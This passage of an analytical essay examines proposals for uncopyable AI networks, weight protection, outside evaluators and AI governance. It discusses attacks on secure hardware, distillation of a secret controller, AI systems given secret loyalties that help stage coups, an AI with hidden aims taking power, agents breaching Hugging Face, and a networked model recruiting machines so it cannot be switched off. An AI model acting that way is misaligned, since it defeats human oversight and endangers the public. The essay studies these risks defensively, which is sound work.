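Keeping the secret layer thin matters because running a whole modern model this way is extremely slow. The 2023 PUMA paper reports that its system for secure computation among three servers took about five minutes to produce one token from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. At that rate, a 700-word answer of roughly 900 tokens would take about three days. Later systems are faster, but still far slower than ordinary inference.

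Kimi K3 would be harder still. It uses 104 billion parameters for each token, about 15 times as many as that LLaMA model. It also picks different experts for each token, and the choice reveals something about the text. Running all the experts would hide the choice, but would use nearly all of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters for each token.

A small controller could be practical if the network uses it rarely. The contributors to Pluralis-8B had a median network delay of 28 milliseconds. At that delay, a control decision that needed 100 rounds of messages would take 2.8 seconds, which is tolerable when deciding whether to continue with a dangerous task. But a chain of reasoning that needed a thousand such decisions would be delayed by about 47 minutes, while a copy with an ordinary controller could finish in seconds.

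Goertzel gives no cost estimate in his essay and reports no working version of the secret control layer. Some parts exist. His colleagues use Hyperon's logic engine to guide software agents and interpret biological data, and they are still debugging and scaling the tools for distributing its knowledge across many machines. He says the mathematics of the new layer is just getting started.

### Whether the network is really needed

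Secret sharing protects only what the network keeps secret. If a copy could reason nearly as well without the controller, an attacker could ignore the controller. Goertzel therefore asks for what he calls essential laterality, meaning reasoning that fails when enough of the right machines are missing. Counting the machines that take part doesn't test for this, because the reasoning may depend on only one of them.

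In his formal definition, reasoning has essential laterality of at least k if removing any set of fewer than k essential participants makes it fail. That can't be quite right as written, because for any k above 1 the reasoning would have to fail whenever a single essential participant dropped out, and raising k further would add nothing. The condition that fits his purpose is that no group of fewer than k participants can reproduce the conclusion. He would then set up the cryptography so that the machines whose knowledge a thought requires are also the ones whose shares unlock the controller for that thought.

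A high threshold makes the system easier to disrupt. If any 60 of 100 machines can run the controller, a thief has to corrupt 60, but a group of 41 can shut it down by refusing to take part. Raising the threshold to 90 makes theft much harder, but then 11 broken machines are enough to stop the controller.

It's also doubtful that the most dangerous abilities need the whole network. Goertzel's case for a large advantage rests on patterns that combine many fields, and he may well be right about running a company or planning a scientific programme. But he also says the system can learn how to reason within biology alone. Someone designing a pathogen might need only that part, along with public knowledge and a good open-weight model to choose the steps. His essay contains no experiment that removes the shared controller and measures the dangerous ability that remains. That experiment would be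 more informative than further work on the cryptography, and he could run it on one machine.

Goertzel argues that the design reduces capability only slightly. His argument assumes that, among the strategies for doing the same thinking, at least one that is hard to fork comes within a small margin ε of the best. He thinks this is probably true because there are many ways to be intelligent, as there are for people.

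That is plausible but untested, and the size of ε depends on what the comparison holds fixed. With unlimited time, a controller split among a hundred machines can make the same choices as one on a single machine, so ε is zero, but with an equal budget and deadline it makes fewer choices and may do much worse. People choose between AIs by comparing what each can do on the same budget, so the equal-budget comparison is the one that matters for Goertzel's recommendation.

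### The weaknesses Goertzel admits

Goertzel considers distillation the main remaining attack. Secret sharing stops an attacker from copying the controller directly, but the attacker can still watch what it does for a long time and train an imitation. He proposes limiting and auditing queries, planting test questions that expose imitators, and making the controller depend on information that keeps changing, such as which machines are available and how reliable each has been.

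Changing information would make an imitation go out of date, which is a good defence for a commercial service but a weaker one against an attacker with one fixed goal. An imitation that was good enough to help with a virus in March will still be good enough in June, because updating the network's reputation scores doesn't change the virus's biology.

The network is also most vulnerable early on, because it hasn't yet built up the protected experience that is supposed to give it an advantage. An attacker who copies it at that stage gets a less capable system, but one they can keep training. Even in a mature network, careless debug logging could expose the controller.

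Goertzel adds that a quorum is worthless if one party can fill it with invented participants. His network therefore needs a reliable way to tell them from real ones, as does the network Long and colleagues propose. In its public run, Pluralis used a central service that approved every machine and could bar its owner. That worked well enough for an experiment, but whoever controls such a service decides who can join and could fill the quorum with their own machines.

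### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a model without revealing its weights to the computer's owner. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside a protected area that other software on the machine can't read. Before sending the key, the weights' owner asks for an attestation, a signed report from the chip that identifies the chip and the software it is running. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with these features, including Nvidia's H100.

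Secure hardware adds far less overhead than multiparty computation because the chip does ordinary arithmetic once the data is inside. For large models the slowdown is usually a few per cent. It also works with existing models, so a developer could use it for a frontier model without redesigning the model. Secure hardware would be the best option if the only goal were to keep capability loss small.

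Its record on security is worse. In 2018 researchers showed that an attack called Foreshadow could read secrets from the protected areas of Intel processors, including the keys that sign attestations. Intel issued fixes, but other attacks followed. In October 2025 a team with members from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The parts cost under $1,000. The team used the device to recover signing keys from up-to-date Intel machines, and showed that such keys could also undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. With a forged attestation, an attacker could trick the weights' owner into sending the decryption key to an unprotected machine.

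Intel and AMD don't promise to stop attackers who can physically tamper with a machine. That limit is reasonable in a guarded data centre, where a thief would have to get past the guards and open a server unnoticed. But it's a serious gap in an open network, because every participant owns a machine and can take it apart at home.

Secure hardware could still strengthen a split model. If each machine kept its shard in a protected area, an attacker would have to get assigned to every stage and also break the protection on each one. The random matrices could also stay inside the chip, hidden from the participant. But a flaw in one common type of chip might expose all the stages at once, so using chips from several makers would help.

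### Commercial value and dangerous ability

Long and colleagues designed their method to protect revenue, so that contributors can charge for a model they trained together. They couldn't do that if any participant could run it alone. For that purpose, it is enough to make stealing the model cost 60% as much as training one, because a thief might as well train a new model.

The danger depends on whether an attacker can afford a copy above the catastrophe threshold, not on that proportion, and such a copy may be much worse than the original. An attacker could stop the repair once the model was good enough for one task. The tests also measured general text prediction, not any dangerous skill. The cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling, so a repair that costs $5 million this year may cost much less in two years, even if nobody finds a better attack.

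Keeping the weights inside a network also achieves little if equally dangerous weights are free to download. The split models that exist in late 2026 are far weaker than the best open-weight models, so there is no safety reason to protect them yet. Such a network would matter for safety only if its model became more capable than the open ones and stayed hard to copy, and nobody has shown that it can do either.

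No design that leaves every participant without a whole copy has yet been shown to stop a capable attacker from taking a model's dangerous abilities, as opposed to its commercial value. Random matrices look promising against an attacker with a tiny share of a large network, if the method survives real tests. Goertzel's secret controller would help only if dangerous reasoning depends on it, which is the claim he has the least evidence for. Anyone protecting a frontier model's weights today would do better to split them among several guarded data centres, with secure chips from different makers and a different organisation in charge of each site. That would reduce the model's capability only a little, but the public would have to trust a handful of organisations not to pool their shares.

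## Who governs an AI that cannot be copied

If an AI cannot be copied, everyone who uses it has to go through whoever runs it. Goertzel claims that the main danger then comes from the people who run it. His design would not remove that danger, because authorised users could still misuse the system. He would therefore add refusals and limits on how often anyone can query it. For a task that draws on biology, chemistry and security, he suggests requiring approval from trusted machines in each field, plus independent checkers and a governing group. Cryptography can ensure that enough members approve a task, but not that the task is good.

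Not all of the remaining danger comes from how the system is governed. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 although their developers never intended it, and a system with excellent managers could do something similar. But good managers would be more likely to notice and stop it, which is why Goertzel's stewardship parameter covers competence as well as good intentions.

### A closed model run by one company

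The executives of a company that runs a closed model decide what it may do and who may use it. They can ban a customer who abuses the model or switch it off for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. Abuse by the executives themselves is harder to stop, because the staff who monitor accounts work for them.

Until recently, outsiders usually tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can do harm inside the company long before then, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. Much of the risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the Hugging Face breach supports its case,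 since the behaviour behind it arose much earlier in development than any final test.

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun receiving this access. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk staff. Customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can dispute a redaction in public without revealing the redacted information.

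Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic will pay another evaluator, Accenture, directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published an open letter opposing such ties. By the letter's standard, Accenture looks like a poor choice.

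On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the assessors credible but argues that the agreements don't provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

METR's access at Anthropic is a large improvement on testing a finished model. Its main weakness is that the companies choose their own evaluators and no law requires them to keep any.

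The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September, leaves that weakness in place. President Trump signed it with six AI companies, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Each company promises to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside evaluator and have a board committee oversee all of this. The accord is one page long, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that Trump described the approach as "self-policing". The accord sets no common auditor or testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*.

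The accord also focuses on models that misbehave. The dangers it mentions include biological and chemical threats and models that hack into other systems. An executive who uses an obedient model for his own ends is a different problem. The board committee might restrain him if its members found out and were willing to act.

OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation would give outsiders little more power. Goertzel calls it toothless because the government's evaluator would assess frontier models but could not block their release.

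### How a few people could seize power

Seizing a country has always taken the cooperation of many people. Even a dictator needs soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the government running, and some of them may refuse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI could remove this limit once it surpasses top human experts in areas such as strategy, hacking and weapons design. Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways this could happen:

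- Leaders could replace people with AI systems that obey only them. An army in a hurry might buy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. Those systems would help to build the next generation and pass the loyalty on, until some of their successors ended up controlling weapons.
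- A few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, develop new weapons or hack the robots that an army already has.

Safety measures that keep a dangerous AI away from lone actors also make exclusive access more likely, and exclusive access is one of the conditions for a coup. A developer whose AI can design weapons has good reason to keep it from the public and from most of its own staff, but the chief executive can probably still demand full access. If AI also does the company's research, few employees will be able to notice how the chief executive uses that access.

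Forethought thinks it would be hard for a small group to take over a country if everyone had equally capable AI, because different groups could keep one another in check. Open-weight models provide some of this protection. If they trail the frontier by six months and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months, the best open-weight model can handle tasks about 35% as long as the frontier model can. But if using AI to do AI research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lag would leave open-weight models handling tasks only 1/64 as long, so they would offer less protection as the leading company's advantage grew.

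The argument faces several objections. AI is nowhere near capable enough yet, as Forethought accepts, and the first two routes also require governments to put AI in charge of soldiers' and officials' work. Armies buy cautiously and would test for hidden loyalties, and rival AI companies would watch one another. Anyone who takes power with an AI's help also has to trust it.

Forethought has a reasonable answer to most of these objections. War or the threat of it could push an army to buy AI before it has finished testing it. The company with the best AI might also be the only one able to check that AI properly. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening, so a country needn't automate its whole army to be at risk. An AI with hidden aims might help with a coup and then take power itself. That risk should deter a careful plotter,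 but it wouldn't help anyone if he went ahead.

Rivalry between companies is the strongest objection, and Forethought agrees that the risk is significantly higher with a single leading project. It advises developers to share their most powerful systems with several independent parties and to secure them even against their own senior executives. It also advises governments to buy military AI from more than one supplier and to make sure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

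There are no past cases from which to estimate the probability of such a coup. But the remedies are a small burden compared with the harm, and many of them would also limit ordinary abuses of power. Embedded evaluators could look for secret loyalties, but Forethought warns that this might require more access to training data and a model's internal workings than auditors usually get. METR can't see the architecture of Anthropic's models.

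### Lasting lock-in

Dictators eventually die, and their successors have aims of their own. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI could make a regime last far longer, possibly for millions of years. It defines lock-in as an event after which far fewer long-term futures remain likely, such as human extinction or the creation of a permanent world government with fixed values.

The argument has three steps. A regime would first store its values in AI systems that could apply them to new situations, with many backup copies and error correction to keep the data intact. It would then need to stop those systems' aims from drifting as they learned. For important decisions, the regime could start fresh copies with the original values, give them the facts and take a majority vote. If each of 11 copies independently had a 10% chance of judging wrongly, the majority would be wrong only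 about once in 3,400 decisions. Finally, the regime would have to defend itself by watching everyone else closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

Drift is the weakest part of this argument. Voting removes random errors, but copies of one system tend to make the same mistakes, so all 11 might drift together. Forethought suggests that a cautious regime could keep its AI away from ideas that might change its values, even if that meant halting philosophy or technological progress. The argument also assumes that someone has learned how to give an AI lasting aims. Forethought thinks this is achievable with enough time and effort, but doesn't claim that anyone will manage it.

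Forethought argues about what would be feasible, not what is likely. Perhaps almost nobody would choose to create a regime they couldn't later change. Some stability would also be welcome, since the same methods could preserve democracy or enforce a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

Uncopyable AI makes lock-in easier, because a regime that holds the only powerful AI has no rivals to suppress. Goertzel's network would face a milder form of lock-in. He wants constitutional limits on what its members can do collectively, but rules firm enough to restrain a bad majority would also restrain a later majority that had good reasons to change them.

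### Voting in a network without an owner

Goertzel considers the weak points of central control "much worse" than those of a decentralised network. In a network without an owner, no chief executive can give orders. He expects the network's aims to be some blend of its participants' aims, and he thinks this blend would be closer to the general good than a company's pursuit of profit or a state's pursuit of power. How close it would be depends on how the network counts votes.

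Many blockchain organisations count votes by stake. Members hold tokens, which they can buy and sell, and each token carries one vote. Someone with a million tokens therefore has as much say as 10,000 people with 100 each. A rule that looks fairer counts the square root of each account's tokens, which gives the large holder 1,000 votes and each small holder 10. A network could also give every account one vote, however many tokens it holds.

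The fairer rules fail if the large holder can pretend to be many people, which is a Sybil attack. In this example, the large holder divides the million tokens equally among fake accounts, and all 10,000 small holders vote the other way:

| Voting rule | Large holder's share with 1 account | With 10,000 accounts | With 100,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Square root of tokens | 1% | 50% | 76% |
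| One vote per account | 0.01% | 50% | 91% |

One vote per token is the only rule here that fake accounts can't distort, but it gives power to the rich by design. The other rules need someone to check that the voters are real people, and whoever does the checking gains power.

Goertzel plans to weight votes partly by reputation, which members would earn through good conduct or useful work. Reputation is harder to buy than tokens, but members can sell their accounts, and an attacker could have AI agents do honest work under thousands of names and then vote as a bloc. A reputation system also favours early members, including the people who design it.

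Votes in existing blockchain organisations, usually called DAOs (decentralised autonomous organisations), are highly concentrated. In 2022 the analytics firm Chainalysis studied ten large DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. A study of Compound, Uniswap and ENS by Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer that year also found that a small number of addresses held most of the votes, though these large holders rarely overturned what smaller ones wanted. That is somewhat reassuring, but these DAOs mostly run financial services and internet names. Large holders would have much more reason to use their votes if they could gain control of a superintelligent AI.

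Low turnout makes capture cheaper. If the owners of only 10% of the tokens usually vote, a buyer with 11% can outvote them all. An attacker may need to hold the tokens only briefly. In April 2022 someone borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to gain a two-thirds majority in a project called Beanstalk, and passed a proposal that sent its funds to the attacker. Beanstalk lost about $180 million. A network can prevent this kind of attack by making people hold their tokens for some time before they vote.

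Goertzel acknowledges that large holders can capture stake-weighted voting and calls governance capture an unsolved engineering problem. He proposes to address it with a combination of reputation, wide participation and constitutional limits. When he wrote in June 2026, SingularityNET's existing platform was running, but he and his colleagues were still rolling out ASI:Chain, the network meant to have these protections. He called a robust constitutional collective "a design goal, not a guarantee". He published no results showing that these mechanisms had protected a vote against a determined buyer.

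Ownership by contribution has a similar weakness. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, proposes that people who train a model together should own it in proportion to the computing they supply. Long expects this to spread power more widely than today's companies do, and to give smaller countries a share in models they couldn't afford to train alone. But he notes that large data centres could join too. The rules would then allow a technology company to own most of the model by supplying most of the computing.

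### Forking as a check on those in charge

Open-source developers can respond to captured governance by copying the project and leaving. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman called leaving a declining organisation "exit" and staying to try to change it "voice". Leaders take complaints more seriously from members who could credibly leave.

The best-known example in blockchains is the Ethereum split of 2016. Investors had put about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency, into The DAO, a program on Ethereum that acted as an investment fund. In June an attacker exploited a flaw in the program and moved about a third of the money into an account that nobody could withdraw from for several weeks. Ethereum's leading developers proposed changing the blockchain's records so that investors could recover their money. Opponents thought a blockchain was worthless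 if its leaders could undo transactions they disliked.

On 20 July most of the network adopted the change. The opponents kept running the unaltered version, now called Ethereum Classic, and everyone who had held ether before the split had the same amount on both networks. The majority got the money back without forcing the minority to accept the new records. But most developers and users stayed with the altered version, and its currency became far more valuable.

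A fork can also let users escape a takeover. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind Steem, a social network on a blockchain, along with the company's large holding of tokens. The people whom users had elected to run the network froze those tokens. Sun then persuaded several cryptocurrency exchanges to vote with their customers' tokens, and replaced the elected operators with his own. He kept control of Steem, but many users responded by copying its code and records to a new network, Hive, which left out the company's tokens.

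If Steem had been an AI that could not be copied, Sun's opponents would have had to leave it behind, giving up a tool that everyone who stayed could still use. The further Goertzel's network pulled ahead of everything else, the more its members would lose by leaving and the less its leaders would have to fear from them. The lead over breakaway copies that would protect the public from a lone terrorist would also protect bad leaders from their own members.

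Hirschman's theory also offers a partial defence of uncopyable systems. He observed that easy exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first. He argued that Nigeria's railways had stayed bad despite competition from lorries because the customers who would have complained loudest had switched to road transport. An uncopyable network would keep its best critics, but they would help only if they had enough votes to change something.

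A network might be able to let large groups of dissenters leave while still stopping a lone thief. If any 40 of 100 members could together run the secret controller, a faction of 40 could break away and use it on their own machines, while one person with a single share couldn't run it. But 40 corrupt members could do the same, and so could one attacker with 40 fake identities. The low threshold would also make the controller harder to stop, since 61 members would have to refuse to run it. Goertzel doesn't propose this speculative extension of his design, but it would give his network something like the threat of a fork that restrains open-source leaders.

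### The no-off problem

A few people can cut the power to a dangerous AI in a company's data centre, but Long warns that nobody may be able to do so in a network without an owner. The model keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold all its parts, so shutting it down means persuading the participants to leave at about the same time. He calls this the no-off problem and considers it the most significant long-term risk of the kind of network he wants to build.

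Suppose a model has eight stages, each run by 125 machines, and works as long as at least one machine is running at every stage. If each owner independently has a 90% chance of switching off when asked, about 100 of the 1,000 machines remain, and the chance that some stage has none left is about 1 in 65,000. If each owner has a 99% chance of switching off, that chance rises to 93%. A shutdown would therefore need almost everyone's cooperation, and even then newcomers could join while a few machines were still running.

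If the model earns participants an income, they would also lose that income by switching off, and outsiders would have a reason to take their places. A very persuasive model could recruit machines itself, and Long points out that this would not require self-awareness.

Bitcoin shows how well payment attracts computers to a network without an owner. Long cites an estimate that Bitcoin mining used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, roughly 70 times what 350,000 H100s would draw at full power. China banned Bitcoin mining in 2021, when it had a large share of the world's miners. Bitcoin's total computing power fell by about half but recovered by the end of the year as miners moved elsewhere. Bitcoin's specialised machines can't run an AI, and AI chips come from a much more concentrated industry, so governments might do better against an AI network. But the ban shows that even a large country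 can't be sure of stopping such a network alone.

Long suggests an emergency measure for stopping a training run. If the network only spot-checks its members' work, outsiders could join repeatedly and supply false corrections until they ruined the model. They would lose the deposits members must put down, so nobody would do this for profit, but a government might pay for it. The measure would become less effective as the network got better at detecting false work, and Long thinks disrupting the communications infrastructure might then be the only option left. Sabotaging the training also wouldn't affect a model that has already been trained.

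Unextractable weights make the problem worse. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method of continually changing the shards prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the model's weights. Investigators couldn't search the whole model for signs of hidden aims, for example. They add that this could attract people who want to run a harmful AI service without fear of a takedown or forensic analysis. They propose that a varied group of participants monitor the model's behaviour together, enforce rules on its use and publish continuous measurements.

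That remedy relies on the same participants who profit from keeping the model running. It also undermines one of Long's main arguments for such networks, their transparency. He expects the training data and methods to be public, and says this would remove the risk of harmful behaviour that was planted or emerged unnoticed. Public training data would make deliberate poisoning easier to find. But nobody can reliably predict everything a model will learn from its data, so investigators would still want to examine the finished model.

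Goertzel's design gives members a better way to restrain the AI. Most of the network's reasoning would be readable, and a large enough group of members could stop its secret controller by refusing to take part. The ordinary reasoning would continue without the controller, though more slowly and less intelligently. He also plans an audit layer that would record which members approved each decision and prove selected facts about the decision without exposing the controller. Auditors could check that the network followed its rules, but they could not read the full policy behind its most important choices.

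Long argues that his kind of network would reduce overall risk despite the no-off problem, because companies would cooperate instead of racing and no single owner could dominate. This argument is reasonable if the model turns out to be safe, but poor if it turns out to be dangerous. Someone at a company can stop its AI, even if the company might be slow to do so.

### Public and international ownership

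Governments could own or supervise a shared AI instead. Public ownership alone doesn't prevent copying. In 2025, the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL published the weights of their model Apertus, so anyone can fork it. For an AI too dangerous to publish, the proposals differ mainly in how many such systems should exist and how countries would share control.

The oldest model is the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal for an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States offered to give up its bombs once controls were in place, but the Soviet Union wanted it to disarm first, and the plan failed. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed something similar for AI, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC). Its member countries would run the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, under strict security, while everyone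 else observed a moratorium.

MAGIC would leave few places to steal a frontier model from and would end the race between companies. But it would also create a single project with an enormous lead, the situation in which Forethought considers the risk of a coup highest. Forethought advises governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against a takeover from within. One advantage of an international project over a national one is that officials from rival countries would have strong reasons to watch each other, though they would still need the technical ability to spot a secret loyalty.

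Intelsat, an organisation founded in 1964 to run communications satellites, shows how countries with very different contributions can share a system. Votes were proportional to investment, which gave the United States 61% at first, and a later agreement capped any one member at 40%. The arrangement worked for decades, partly because the United States had the technology and other countries preferred a minority share to none. The United States would probably dominate an AI version at first too, but China has its own frontier developers and would have much less reason to accept that than most countries had in the 1960s.

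Countries could also leave development to separate companies and agree on when all of them must stop. Anthropic has called for the ability to pause, with companies in several countries able to verify that the others have paused too. Goertzel objects that verification works only while frontier AI needs large, visible data centres, and that his own network would end that need if it succeeded. Anthropic compares its idea with nuclear arms control but concedes that those agreements took decades to build and that there won't be as much time with AI.

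As long as frontier AI needs such data centres, several closed developers under compulsory outside inspection look safer than one world project or a network without an owner. Competition would limit how far any one executive could get ahead, inspectors could look for secret loyalties, and each developer could still switch its system off. This would need laws that give inspectors access without a company's consent, which neither the White House accord nor the companies' pledges provide. There would also be several sets of weights to guard, and a state that stole one would have a copy the inspectors couldn't reach.
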